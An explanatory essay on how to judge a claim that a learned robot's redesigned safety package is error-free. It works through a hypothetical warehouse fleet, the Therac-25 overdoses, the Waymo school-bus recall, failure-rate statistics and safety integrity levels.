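# Judging whether the safety package of a learned robot is free of errors

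## What "error-free" means for a robot that has learned its behaviour

A learned robot gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Its learned policy is a trained network that turns what the robot senses into what it does. Around the policy, the maker builds a safety package of sensors, software, limits and stopping devices that together are meant to prevent harm. Learned robots are just starting to work in factories and warehouses. Mint reported in July 2026 that humanoid robots from Agility, an Oregon company, work inside a Plexiglas cage at an auto-parts factory, and that a humanoid in China had kicked a small child during a performance. Before anyone removes such a cage, somebody has to judge the safety package, and the team that built it may say that a redesign has left it free of errors. Whether any evidence can support that claim depends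 on what the team means by "free of errors".

### How training makes a policy

A conventional industrial robot follows a program, so an engineer can find out what it does when a gate opens by looking up the line that deals with the gate. A learned robot instead follows a policy, which the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes as a map from observed states to control actions. This map is a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights.

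Training often begins with demonstrations. An expert performs the task, for instance by steering the robot remotely, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, which measures how far the network's output is from what the expert did. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), a review of the field, calls this method imitation learning. The loss rarely reaches zero, and the National Academies point out that even zero loss on the training data would guarantee nothing about new inputs. *Training in Deployment* (2026) describes how small errors can compound as the robot moves, until it is in a situation unlike anything in its training data.

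Through trial and error, a robot can learn behaviour that nobody demonstrated. In reinforcement learning, the network acts and receives a numerical reward or penalty, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to favour actions that earn more reward. Developers do much of this in simulation, where a fall does no damage. *Introducing Helix 02*, the American company Figure's own account of its latest humanoid system, describes a network of ten million weights that keeps the robot balanced and issues motor commands a thousand times a second. Figure trained it on more than 1,000 hours of human motion data, in over 200,000 simulated environments running in parallel, and used it to replace 109,504 lines of hand-written code. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that there are no data on the robot's error rates or on how many attempts the published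 footage took.

Fine-tuning then fits a general policy to a particular job. *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026) describes a typical sequence. Developers first fine-tune the robot on expert demonstrations, which makes it reliable as long as conditions resemble those demonstrations. They then put it to work, record its attempts, have people step in where it goes wrong, and train it again on the resulting data. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) follows a similar sequence. This extra training reduces failures but does not eliminate them. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025), which applied such a method to making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes, reports roughly half as many failures as before. Further training also changes weights used in other situations, so it can cause a regression, which is a failure in something that worked before.

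### What nobody can read off the weights

The finished network contains no rules that a person could check one by one. The National Academies say that engineers cannot inspect the inside of a large network to find errors or gaps in what its training covered. Engineers also have no complete specification to check the network against. Nobody can specify what counts as a person in terms of pixels, the way an engineer can specify what a speed limiter must do in metres per second, and that is a large part of the reason for using a trained network. The textbook chapter *Safety* concludes that learned models have no meaningful functional specification and that designers should treat them as unreliable components.

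Small changes in input can also change the robot's action, sometimes drastically. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten robot policies on simulated household-style tasks, changing one thing at a time, such as the camera position, the arm's starting pose, the lighting or the background. One widely used policy, π0, succeeded in 94.2% of attempts under the original conditions, but in only 15.8% with the camera moved and 6.6% with the arm starting from a different pose. With a new background, it still succeeded in 78.5%.

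The researchers' most telling experiment tested whether another of the policies followed its instructions. When they deleted the instruction altogether, the success rate on one group of tasks barely changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the arm still tended to go for the original object. Rewording the instruction had hardly hurt this policy, which a developer could have mistaken for a good grasp of language. Only an experiment like this would have shown that the robot was not doing what it was told.

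Newer policies have removed only some of this fragility. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which uses the same set of perturbations, a policy's success rate drops by only 1.6 percentage points when the lighting changes but falls to 9.8% when the camera moves. Physical robots are also sensitive to camera position. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a robot whose camera was in a position absent from its training completed a delicate task with a headphone stand in 5 of 30 attempts, and in 14 of 30 with the improved method. With a laptop lid, which is larger and more forgiving, the improved method succeeded in all 30 attempts.

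These figures measure whether the robot did its job, and a failure such as dropping a headphone doesn't injure anyone. They still matter for safety because a safety package may contain a trained network, such as a person detector, that learns from examples in the same general way. Many trained networks always return the same output for the same input, so the common practice of calling learned robots "probabilistic" and older ones "deterministic", as Mint does, is slightly misleading. The uncertainty is about which inputs the robot will encounter and how the network will respond to those nobody has tried.

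### Fifty robots in a warehouse

In a hypothetical warehouse, fifty wheeled robots each use a learned policy to steer between the racks. Their maker has redesigned the safety package, which now has a learned person detector, a speed limiter, and a protective stop that halts the robot when someone is in its path.

The package has to act each time a person enters a robot's path, which engineers call a demand. Each robot meets 20 demands in a 16-hour working day, or one every 48 minutes. The fleet meets 1,000 a day, or 300,000 in a year of 300 working days. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the package fails on one of these demands picked at random.

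That chance depends on where the robots work and what people do there. The operating domain is the set of places, conditions and tasks for which the robot is approved, such as a particular building, its lighting and the loads carried. The operational profile is how often each kind of situation occurs in real use. Suppose the detector misses anyone kneeling on the floor partly behind a pallet, and one demand in 100,000 involves such a person. The defect then adds one in 100,000 to the probability of failure on demand, and the fleet would have about three such failures a year on average. In a warehouse where people kneel ten times as often, the same software would fail about thirty times a year.

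When the protective stop works, it puts the robot into a safe state, a condition in which it harms nobody. For a wheeled robot, standing still is usually enough. A two-legged robot is harder to stop safely because a humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you", as a safety engineer told Mint. The International Organization for Standardization expects to publish a standard on this problem by mid-2028. Some makers also add a guard, a separate, simple component that monitors the robot and can override the learned policy, but the warehouse robots do not have one yet.

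### Faults, failures and harm

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues that tried to settle the vocabulary, defines an error as an incorrect internal state that results from a fault and may or may not lead to a failure. People who call a system error-free usually mean instead that it has no faults or that it does not fail.

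A fault is a defect in the design, the code or the trained weights. A failure occurs when the system does something it must not do or doesn't do something it must. The detector's inability to detect kneeling people is a fault, even when the building is empty. The failure occurs when somebody kneels and the robot keeps rolling. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant until a particular input activates it. Even a failure may not cause injury, because the person may look up and move.

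Hardware can also fail in a different way, when a brake wears out or a cable breaks. Nobody can predict when this will happen, but the maker can estimate the rate from many similar parts. A second brake helps a good deal, since two sound brakes seldom break in the same minute. Duplication does not help with a design fault. All fifty robots carry identical weights, so whatever defeats the detector in one defeats it in the others, and a second copy of the detector fed the same images would miss the same person. The situations that activate the fault arrive by chance, so it still makes sense to speak of a probability of failure on demand, even though the fault itself is not random.

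Reliability and safety are also different properties. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time under given conditions, and safety as the absence of accidents. A warehouse robot can reliably complete every delivery on time and still be unsafe because it takes blind corners at full speed. Another might stop for every passing shadow and abandon half its deliveries, which makes it unreliable but very safe. The two goals can conflict. If the manager complains about needless stops and the maker responds by making the detector less sensitive, the robot completes more deliveries but fails to detect more people. A low rate of failed tasks is therefore weak evidence about harm, although it is often the figure a developer has.

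### Three readings of the claim

The weakest reading of "error-free" is that the package has no known faults, which describes the team's knowledge as much as the robot. The evidence for it is the record of which tests the team ran, what it found, what it repaired, and what incidents customers reported. A team that never looked for faults can make this claim as truthfully as one that searched hard for a year and fixed everything it found. A package with the kneeling-person fault meets this standard until someone finds the fault.

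A bolder team may mean that the package has no faults at all, known or unknown. To support that claim, the team needs a complete specification of correct behaviour and a way to check every part of the package against it. Careful inspection might come close for a few lines of code that compare a sensor reading with a threshold. For the learned detector, the claim is hard even to state. A fault in the detector is a region of possible images that the network gets wrong, not a single defective weight. The usual substitute for a specification is a set of labelled images, which leaves out almost every image the robot will receive.

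For the people in the aisles, the most important meaning of "error-free" is that the package will not fail in its stated use. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-Based Systems*, calls a system perfect if it never fails in a specified operating environment, however long it runs. He adds that if failures can come only from faults, a perfect system is a fault-free one. In the warehouse, either claim can be true without the other. A package with flawless software can still fail when a brake wears out, and a package with the kneeling-person fault could be perfect, as far as that fault goes, in a building where nobody ever kneels near a moving robot. An assessor should watch for the second case, because a team can make a false claim true by narrowing the stated use without changing the robot.

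Perfection is also a stronger claim than a very low failure rate. If the package failed on one demand in a million, the chance of at least one failure over the fleet's 300,000 demands a year would be about 26%, and over ten years about 95%. A perfect package would never fail. Nobody can be certain that a package is perfect, so assessors use a probability of imperfection, which is their degree of belief that a component is not perfect. This differs from the probability of failure on demand. An assessor might think there is a 10% chance that the detector has a fault that matters in this warehouse, but that any such fault would cause a failure only once in many years.

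Evidence for this reading has to concern behaviour across the operating domain, weighted by the operational profile. It can come from tests on realistic demands, proofs about what the network can output, and experience in service. A safety case uses this evidence to argue in writing that the system is safe enough for a stated use. "Safe enough" is the usual standard because, according to the National Academies, perfect safety does not exist and a system counts as safe when its risk falls below a level society tolerates.

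Each of these claims is relative to a specification, and the specification can be wrong. Leveson gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Its landing legs produced a spurious signal as they unfolded during the descent, which was normal for legs of that type. Following its requirements, the software treated the signal as evidence of touchdown and shut off the engines too early. The lander crashed even though the legs and the software had both met their specifications.

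The same could happen in the warehouse. If the written requirement is to detect any person standing or walking in the robot's path, a detector that misses a kneeling picker still meets it. Tests based on that requirement would pass, and a proof based on it would succeed. Avižienis and colleagues avoid this problem by judging failure against what the system is for, even if the written requirement says something else, and they count the bad requirement itself as a fault. They also concede that people may recognise such a fault only from its consequences.

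## Why a team may believe its redesign has removed the errors

A team that calls its redesign error-free usually has reasons. Suppose one of the fifty warehouse robots failed to stop for a picker carrying a tall carton before the redesign. The engineers traced the failure to the person detector, whose training images showed hardly anyone with a carton in front of their face. They added such images, retrained the detector and restaged the scene 200 times, and the robot stopped every time. The new package passed the maker's tests, the fleet worked for a month without an incident, and an outside assessor approved the change.

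A detector can still miss people kneeling behind a pallet even if all of this is true. The engineers did not consider kneeling people when they looked for the cause, collected the images or wrote the tests. The quiet month is also weak evidence, because the kneeling fault seldom causes a failure. The maker of a radiotherapy machine gave several of the same reasons in 1985, as did a robotaxi company in 2025.

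### Finding a cause

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Hospitals in the US and Canada installed eleven. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

The Therac-25 treated patients with either electrons or X-rays, and a rotating turntable moved the equipment for each into the beam. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times as strong, so a patient could receive an enormous dose if the turntable was in the wrong position. Three microswitches signalled the turntable's position to the computer. AECL's earlier Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, but the Therac-25 relied on software for much of that protection.

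On 26 July 1985, a machine in Hamilton, Ontario, shut down five seconds into a treatment and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed, which was normal practice because the machine often stopped for harmless reasons. It shut down the same way each time, and after the fifth pause the key no longer resumed treatment. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment.

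AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction. They suspected that a microswitch had failed briefly, so they wired in that error and found real weaknesses. One wrong bit from the switches could leave the computer unable to determine the turntable's position, and a locking plunger could extend when the turntable was far out of place. The engineers changed the design so that the computer could still determine the position if any one switch failed, and they added a software check that the turntable was moving. AECL then told hospitals that its analysis showed the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of at least 100,000.

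In its final report on the accident, AECL admitted that it was not sure of the cause. Leveson and Turner think a software error was the more likely cause, because the machine's behaviour and the patient's injuries resembled those in a later accident that investigators attributed to software. AECL had fixed a real problem without knowing whether that problem had caused the overdose.

Even a correct figure for the switches would have covered only one cause of overdoses. If switch failures made up 90% of the danger and software errors the other 10%, making the switches 100,000 times safer would reduce the total danger only tenfold. If switch failures made up only 10% of the danger, the same improvement would reduce the total by just 10%.

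AECL had also left software errors out of an earlier safety analysis, a fault tree from March 1983. A fault tree is a diagram that works back from an accident to the failures that could cause it and gives each a probability. The analysts assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and they excluded any that remained. They put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, but Leveson and Turner could find no justification for this figure. The 1985 claim came from a separate analysis, but it gave hospitals no information about software errors elsewhere in the machine.

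The claim also made the next overdose harder to recognise. AECL finished modifying the machine in Yakima, Washington, in early September 1985. In December a patient there developed a striped burn on her hip. The hospital staff looked for other explanations and X-rayed her heating pad to compare its wires with the stripes. AECL wrote to them in February 1986 that no malfunction of the machine could have caused the damage. The hospital's physicist later explained that the staff had not believed it was an overdose because AECL had said the machine was improved.

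The warehouse team's finding that the training images lacked tall cartons is useful, but it only gives them a hypothesis about one failure. The hypothesis would be stronger if the engineers could show that the old detector failed whenever a carton hid someone's face and worked when the same person put the carton down. Even then, other things might also make the detector miss people.

### Reproducing the failure and passing the tests

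By March 1986, a Therac-25 in Tyler, Texas, had treated more than 500 patients over two years without a serious accident. On 21 March, an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, then moved the cursor up and changed the entry to "e" for electron. When she started the treatment, the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54". Nobody knew at the time that the patient had received a massive overdose.

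Two AECL engineers spent a day running tests and could not reproduce the message. An independent firm looked for an electrical fault and found none. The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April, and four days later the same operator made the same correction with another patient. Both patients died from their overdoses.

After the second accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, and the operator worked together to repeat what she had done. They found that the overdose depended on how fast she edited the prescription. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and it could leave the data-entry stage before an operator had finished correcting the screen. Hager had to practice before he could type fast enough to reproduce the malfunction. An engineer at AECL could not reproduce it until Hager told him that the speed mattered.

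Hager's result is much better evidence than AECL's work on the microswitch because he could produce the actual failure whenever he wanted, whereas AECL had only produced an error it assumed had occurred. If a team can trigger a failure at will, makes one change and can no longer trigger it under identical conditions, the change has probably dealt with that trigger. The warehouse team should therefore also run the old detector through the restaged carton scene. If the old detector stops the robot in most of the 200 runs too, the new one's perfect score is much weaker evidence that the redesign fixed the failure.

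The team also has to consider which conditions it held fixed. If every run used a brown carton in a bright aisle, the team has learned little about a white carton in a dim one. In Fei and colleagues' tests, moving the camera was enough to make a robot policy fail, so the team should not assume that its detector will respond the same way to similar scenes.

Passing a larger set of tests has the same limitation. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, but when they questioned him, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Those hours could have exposed the Tyler fault only if somebody had edited a prescription very quickly, which an engineer working carefully through a test plan might never do. The number of tests matters, but testing a detector only with standing people cannot reveal how it responds to kneeling people, however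 many times the team runs the test.

### Repairs that fail or do damage

A repair can fail to fix a fault or introduce a new one. AECL found problems with the cursor-up key early in 1985 and again that summer, and both times it believed it had fixed them. Leveson and Turner could not determine whether these problems were related to the Tyler accidents. However, an earlier improvement contributed to several accidents. Operators had complained that entering a treatment plan took too long, so AECL let them copy data by pressing the return key, which made entry much faster.

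After another overdose at Yakima in January 1987, AECL made extensive changes, including hardware safeguards against software errors. Leveson and Turner conclude that fixing each software flaw as it turned up had not made the machine safe, and that complex software will always have another bug.

Software repairs can also fail in ordinary cars. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opens a recall query when it doubts that a manufacturer's remedy worked or covered enough vehicles. In October 2026, it opened one into a software update meant to stop the rear-view camera in Ford Maverick pickups from freezing while the driver was reversing. Five owners had complained of frozen images after receiving the update. NHTSA opened two more recall queries within the next two weeks. These queries show that regulators take failed repairs seriously, but they can't be used to estimate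 how often repairs fail, because successful repairs do not attract queries.

Even a low rate of bad repairs adds up in a large redesign. Suppose 95% of repairs work and break nothing, and the outcomes are independent. In a redesign with 20 repairs, the chance that all of them are sound is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the team would more likely than not have at least one bad repair. The 95% is only an illustration, and a team should estimate its own rate from how often it has had to reopen repairs it had marked as finished.

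### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had a much clearer account of its failure than AECL did. US drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it, near children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation that October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

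Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the path.

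This was a subtle regression because the older feature caused trouble only after Waymo changed a different part of the system. An engineer who tested the feature and the predictor separately might have found nothing wrong with either. Waymo does not say in the filing whether the predictor is a trained network, so the case is evidence about changes to complex driving software, not specifically about retraining.

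Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October. On 30 October the company decided to release a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal schedule. It updated the fleet between 5 and 17 November, after what it calls "successful validation", which it does not describe. It decided on a formal recall on 2 December, when all 3,067 affected vehicles already had the new software.

There were signs of other causes even then. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reported six incidents with Atlanta school buses since May, well before the August release. Incidents also continued in Austin, Texas. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) quotes the school district as saying Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December. By mid-January,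 the district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

One of the January incidents involved a human mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes it. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether it was "a school bus with active signals". The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms without a crash.

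The mechanism in Waymo's filing does not explain this event. The car had stopped and stayed stopped, as it was meant to after the hotfix, until a remote assistant gave it the wrong answer. A test of the driving software alone would have missed the problem, because the error came from the assistant, who is also part of the safety package. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects its final report to take 12 to 24 months.

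On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into Waymo's remedy. The agency reports that most of the incidents it had identified in its investigation happened after 17 November 2025, by which date every affected car had the update. It gives no total in its public summary, and Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post, reports that the agency marked the count as confidential.

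NHTSA opened the recall query to assess the remedy and identify what caused the later incidents, and it has not yet reached a conclusion on either. Cars ran the faulty release widely for about nine weeks, from mid-September to 17 November, while almost a year passed between the end of the update and the query. At a constant rate, about 85% of the incidents would have come after the update, so if only a bare majority did, the rate may have fallen a good deal. The later incidents do show that the update did not completely stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses.

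Waymo points out that none of the incidents in the recall led to a collision. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025) that the updates had made the cars better than human drivers in this respect. Human drivers do pass school buses, and on 12 January five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo car. Waymo's safety board considered how often humans do this before deciding on the recall, but the company's filing gives no figures. If the comparison holds, it supports the reasonable claim that the cars are safe enough, which is different from the claim that the repair worked.

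Waymo also says it has had no citations since March 2026 (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). To judge that record, one has to know how long a fleet must go without an incident before that is evidence that the errors are gone.

### What a quiet period proves

Waymo lists 12 citations related to the fault between 25 September and 14 November 2025, a span of 50 days. That is 0.24 a day. Suppose the repair had done nothing and citations kept arriving at random at the same average rate. The chance of a quiet period of *t* days would be

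$$P(\text{no citations in } t \text{ days}) = e^{-0.24t}.$$

If a repair had no effect, there would still be a 19% chance of a first week without citations. The chance of seeing none falls to 5% only after 12.5 days, long enough to expect three citations at the old rate.

School buses do not run every day, so school days are a better unit than calendar days. There were 0.32 citations per weekday over the 37 weekdays from 25 September to 14 November. If the repair had no effect, the chance of two full school weeks without a citation would be 4%, or 20% if schools closed for one of those weeks. Thanksgiving fell in the two weeks after Waymo finished its update, so a lack of citations then would have been weak evidence that the repair worked.

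Fleet growth, by contrast, makes each quiet day stronger evidence that the redesign worked. NHTSA put the fleet at about 2,000 vehicles in October 2025, Waymo's December recall covered 3,067, and a recall that began in April 2026 covered nearly 3,800, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). These counts may not cover quite the same vehicles. If a fleet grows by a quarter and each car drives as before, the expected rate rises from 0.24 citations a day to 0.30, and ten days without a citation are as strong evidence as 12.5 were before. But extra cars add almost nothing to the citation count in a city where nobody films or reports violations.

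A gradual rollout makes it unclear when a fix took effect. If Waymo's hotfix spread evenly through the fleet over 12 days, then on average half the cars were still running the old software during that time, and about 1.4 citations would be expected even if the hotfix worked perfectly. The citation of 14 November therefore doesn't prove that the hotfix failed. Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem* quotes a complaint from Austin's school district, which counted five incidents after Waymo had assured it on 5 November that updates were in place. Those incidents don't prove failure either, because some of the cars may not have had the update yet. Sorting incidents by the car's software version instead of by date would settle such questions.

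Austin's own figures allow a rough check on the repair. By 20 November the district had counted 19 incidents, an average of 1.5 a week, and eight weeks later it had counted 24. If schools were closed for about three of those weeks, the old rate would have produced seven or eight new incidents, compared with the five that occurred. If the repair had no effect, the chance of five or fewer would still be about 24%. Five incidents would fit a repair that halved the rate just as well, so the count isn't enough to distinguish a useless repair from one that effective.

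Seven months or more without a citation is harder to attribute to chance. Even if that period contained only 60 school days, the old rate would have led to about 19 citations, and the chance of none would be negligible. If Waymo's count is complete and the authorities issued citations as readily as before, the rate has fallen. It's hard to credit the November hotfix with that, since incidents continued into January and Waymo says it has made "significant improvements" but doesn't say when. Sixty school days without a citation also wouldn't show that the rate is zero, because there would be a 5% chance of no citations in that time even if the cars were receiving one every 20 school days on average.

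A period without failures can also mean that whatever triggers them has stopped happening for a while. The Therac-20 contained the same software error that caused the overdoses at Tyler, but its hardware kept the beam from turning on. Leveson and Turner report that a Therac-20 used for teaching at the University of Chicago blew fuses as often as three times a week whenever a new class started, then ran for months without trouble. New students made unusual mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. A technician who replaced a part just as the class was gaining experience would have had good reason to think the old part had caused the failures.

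Failures may also go unreported. After the first accident in Tyler, AECL told the hospital that it knew of no other overdoses, even though it had investigated the one in Hamilton eight months earlier. Leveson and Turner also cite a US government study that found the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) knew of fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions that occurred in hospitals.

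In the warehouse, the kneeling-person fault causes an average of three failures in 300 working days, or 0.01 a day. At that rate, a month of 25 working days has a 78% chance of passing without a failure. For a full year the chance is 5%, assuming that the maker changes nothing during the year and that somebody reports every failure. If pickers report only one failure in ten, because in the other cases someone just steps aside and carries on working, a year has a 74% chance of passing without a report. The team's month without a reported failure is therefore almost no evidence that this fault is gone, though it would be better evidence about a fault that used to cause a failure every week.

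### What an assessor's approval covers

An outside assessor can catch what the team has missed, especially since people who have worked hard on a repair tend to look for signs that it succeeded. But the assessor's approval covers only what the assessor examined. After the Hamilton overdose, the FDA audited AECL's modifications, and users then heard that they could return to normal operation. The audit dealt with the changes AECL had chosen to make, so even a flawless audit of the microswitches would have missed a cause that lay in software AECL had not changed.

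NHTSA's role in the Waymo recall was even more limited. The agency told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it does not approve new vehicle technology in advance and that manufacturers certify their own vehicles. A recall number therefore does not show that anyone at NHTSA has tested the remedy. An email from Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, shows that on 24 November 2025, a week after Waymo had finished updating its fleet, the head of NHTSA's defects office was still asking the company whether it had developed a suitable fix.

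Anyone relying on an approval should find out what the assessor was asked to judge, who chose the evidence, and whether the assessor ran any tests the team had not designed. The warehouse assessor may have reviewed the carton images and watched some of the 200 runs. That would justify approving the carton repair but would provide no basis for an opinion on kneeling pickers.

It also helps to ask which of the assessor's recommendations the maker declined. In September 1985, a consultant to the Hamilton clinic advised fitting the Therac-25 with an independent device to check the turntable's position. In November, Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to add such a device and to make the machine stop the treatment completely after a dose-rate malfunction, so that the operator could not press a key to continue. AECL did not install the device at that time, but it reduced the number of times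 an operator could press the key from five to three.

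## Stating the safety claim and the argument for it

When a team says that its redesign has no errors left, an assessor can't tell what observation would prove it wrong. The statement leaves out where the robots will work, which failures count and how many would be too many. The assessor can ask for a more precise claim, which the team reaches in five steps. It fixes the operating domain, lists the hazards, writes safety requirements to deal with them, sets a tolerable rate of failure, and writes out the argument that the package meets that rate. In the warehouse, the result might be:

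> In the approved building and at the approved speeds, the safety package fails to stop a robot for a person in its path on at most one demand in 3 million.

Evidence can count against this claim. If the claim is true, the fleet, which meets 300,000 demands a year, should average at most one such failure every ten years. The chance of two or more in the first year would then be about 0.5%, so an assessor who saw two would have good reason to reject the claim.

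### Fixing the operating domain

The warehouse team would start by describing the building, the floor, the range of lighting, the loads the robots carry and who may enter the aisles. It should also describe what people do there, including things they are not supposed to do, such as sitting behind a pallet to eat lunch. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) warn that a complete description of an open environment is very hard to write. They want safety engineers and machine-learning developers to work on it together, because an assumption that one group makes without telling the other can invalidate the whole argument.

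The team should settle the domain before it sees any test results, so that it can't drop the dim aisles from the description after the detector does badly in them. It also needs to decide how a robot will detect that it has left the domain, for instance when half the lights go out, and what it will do then.

### Finding hazards when nothing has broken

A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as a robot moving towards a person without stopping in time. In traditional analysis, engineers look for parts that might break. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they take each component in turn, ask how it could fail and work out the consequences. A fault tree, like AECL's, starts from the accident instead. For the warehouse hazard, either method would identify a dead camera, a worn brake, a crashed computer and a broken wire, and the engineers could look up a failure rate for each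 part.

However, a robot can roll towards someone kneeling behind a pallet even when its camera, computer and brake all work as their makers intended. The engineers could add a box to the fault tree for "detector misses person", but they wouldn't find its probability in a parts catalogue. AECL's analysts had assigned a probability to a similar box without explaining it.

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed at MIT, examines commands instead of parts. Analysts draw a diagram of the people and systems that control the robot and list the commands that pass between them. For each command, they ask whether it could be dangerous to withhold it, to give it at all, to give it at the wrong time, or to continue it for too long or stop it too soon.

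Asking these questions about the protective stop reveals quite different possible accidents. The robot may fail to stop because its detector reports an empty aisle while someone is kneeling there. It may stop too late for a person who steps out from behind a rack. It may also stop for a picker but move off too soon because it loses track of her when she kneels to reach the bottom shelf. Stopping can itself be dangerous if the robot halts in front of a fire door or just ahead of a forklift truck.

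The analysts then look for ways each of these could happen, including non-technical causes such as pressure from a manager to reduce needless stops. An STPA diagram of Waymo's system in Austin would have shown the remote assistant as one of the car's controllers, and a wrong answer from the assistant would have been an obvious possibility to examine.

ISO 21448, a car industry standard, covers harm that occurs although nothing has broken. Engineers who follow it search for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that expose a weakness in how the system senses or decides. They sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them, then try to fix or restrict the known hazards and discover the unknown ones. A person kneeling behind a pallet would be an unknown hazardous scenario until somebody thought of it or tried it. These engineers would call the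 detector's blind spot a "functional insufficiency" and keep the word "fault" for something that has broken or departs from its design. A team using these terms could truthfully report that it had found no faults while the robots still failed to stop for kneeling people.

The warehouse team needs both kinds of analysis because brakes do wear out. STPA and ISO 21448 help engineers ask better questions, but someone taking part still has to know that pickers kneel, so it helps to include a few pickers.

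Each hazard should lead to at least one requirement that somebody can check. "Detect people reliably" is too vague. The team could instead require the detector to report anyone with at least a fifth of their body in view, in any posture, while they are still far enough away for the robot to stop. For the picker who kneels after the robot has halted, the team could require the robot to stay still until it has accounted for everyone it last detected nearby. Engineers should derive these requirements from the hazards, because requirements based on what the detector already does well will not cover its blind spots.

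### Setting a tolerable rate

The warehouse target is one dangerous failure in ten years of running the fleet. The fleet runs for 240,000 robot-hours a year (50 × 16 × 300) and meets 1.25 demands in each. The target can therefore be a rate per demand or a rate per hour:

$$\frac{1}{10 \times 300{,}000} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{-7} \text{ per demand}$$

$$\frac{1}{10 \times 240{,}000} \approx 4.2 \times 10^{-7} \text{ per robot-hour}$$

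The ten-year target is a judgement about acceptable risk and does not follow from the robot's design. It can be checked by working out the risk to each worker. If there is one dangerous failure in ten years, one such failure in 100 kills somebody, and 100 people share the aisles, each person's chance of being killed is about 1 in 100,000 a year. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested 1 in 1,000 a year as the most that workers should face and 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those limits, an employer has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, so meeting the warehouse target would not excuse the maker from fitting a cheap and effective extra safeguard.

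The right target may also depend on who is judging the risk. If the maker sells the same system to 100 warehouses of this size, the target allows ten dangerous failures a year across all of them. A regulator might object to that total even if a manager would accept the risk in one building.

The target is useful for judging known faults, even though testing may not be able to demonstrate such a low rate. The kneeling-person fault causes three failures a year on average, 30 times as many as the target allows for all causes together, so a team that knows about it can't dismiss it as rare.

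### What an integrity level means

Machine builders usually state such a target as a level. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, has four safety integrity levels (SIL). ISO 13849, which covers machine control systems, has five performance levels, from a to e. Both standards define their levels by the rate of dangerous failures per hour, which is easy to convert into failures of the warehouse fleet.

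| Dangerous failures per hour | IEC 61508 | ISO 13849 | Average for the warehouse fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none | a | 2.4 to 24 a year |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | b and c | one in 4 years to 2.4 a year |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | d | one in 42 years to one in 4 years |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | e | one in 417 years to one in 42 years |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 | none | one in 4,167 years to one in 417 years |

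The target of 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ falls within SIL 2 and performance level d. ISO 13849 also has a chart for choosing a level without this arithmetic. The user judges how badly the machine could hurt someone, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. For serious injuries, frequent exposure and a reasonable chance of escape, the chart also gives level d.

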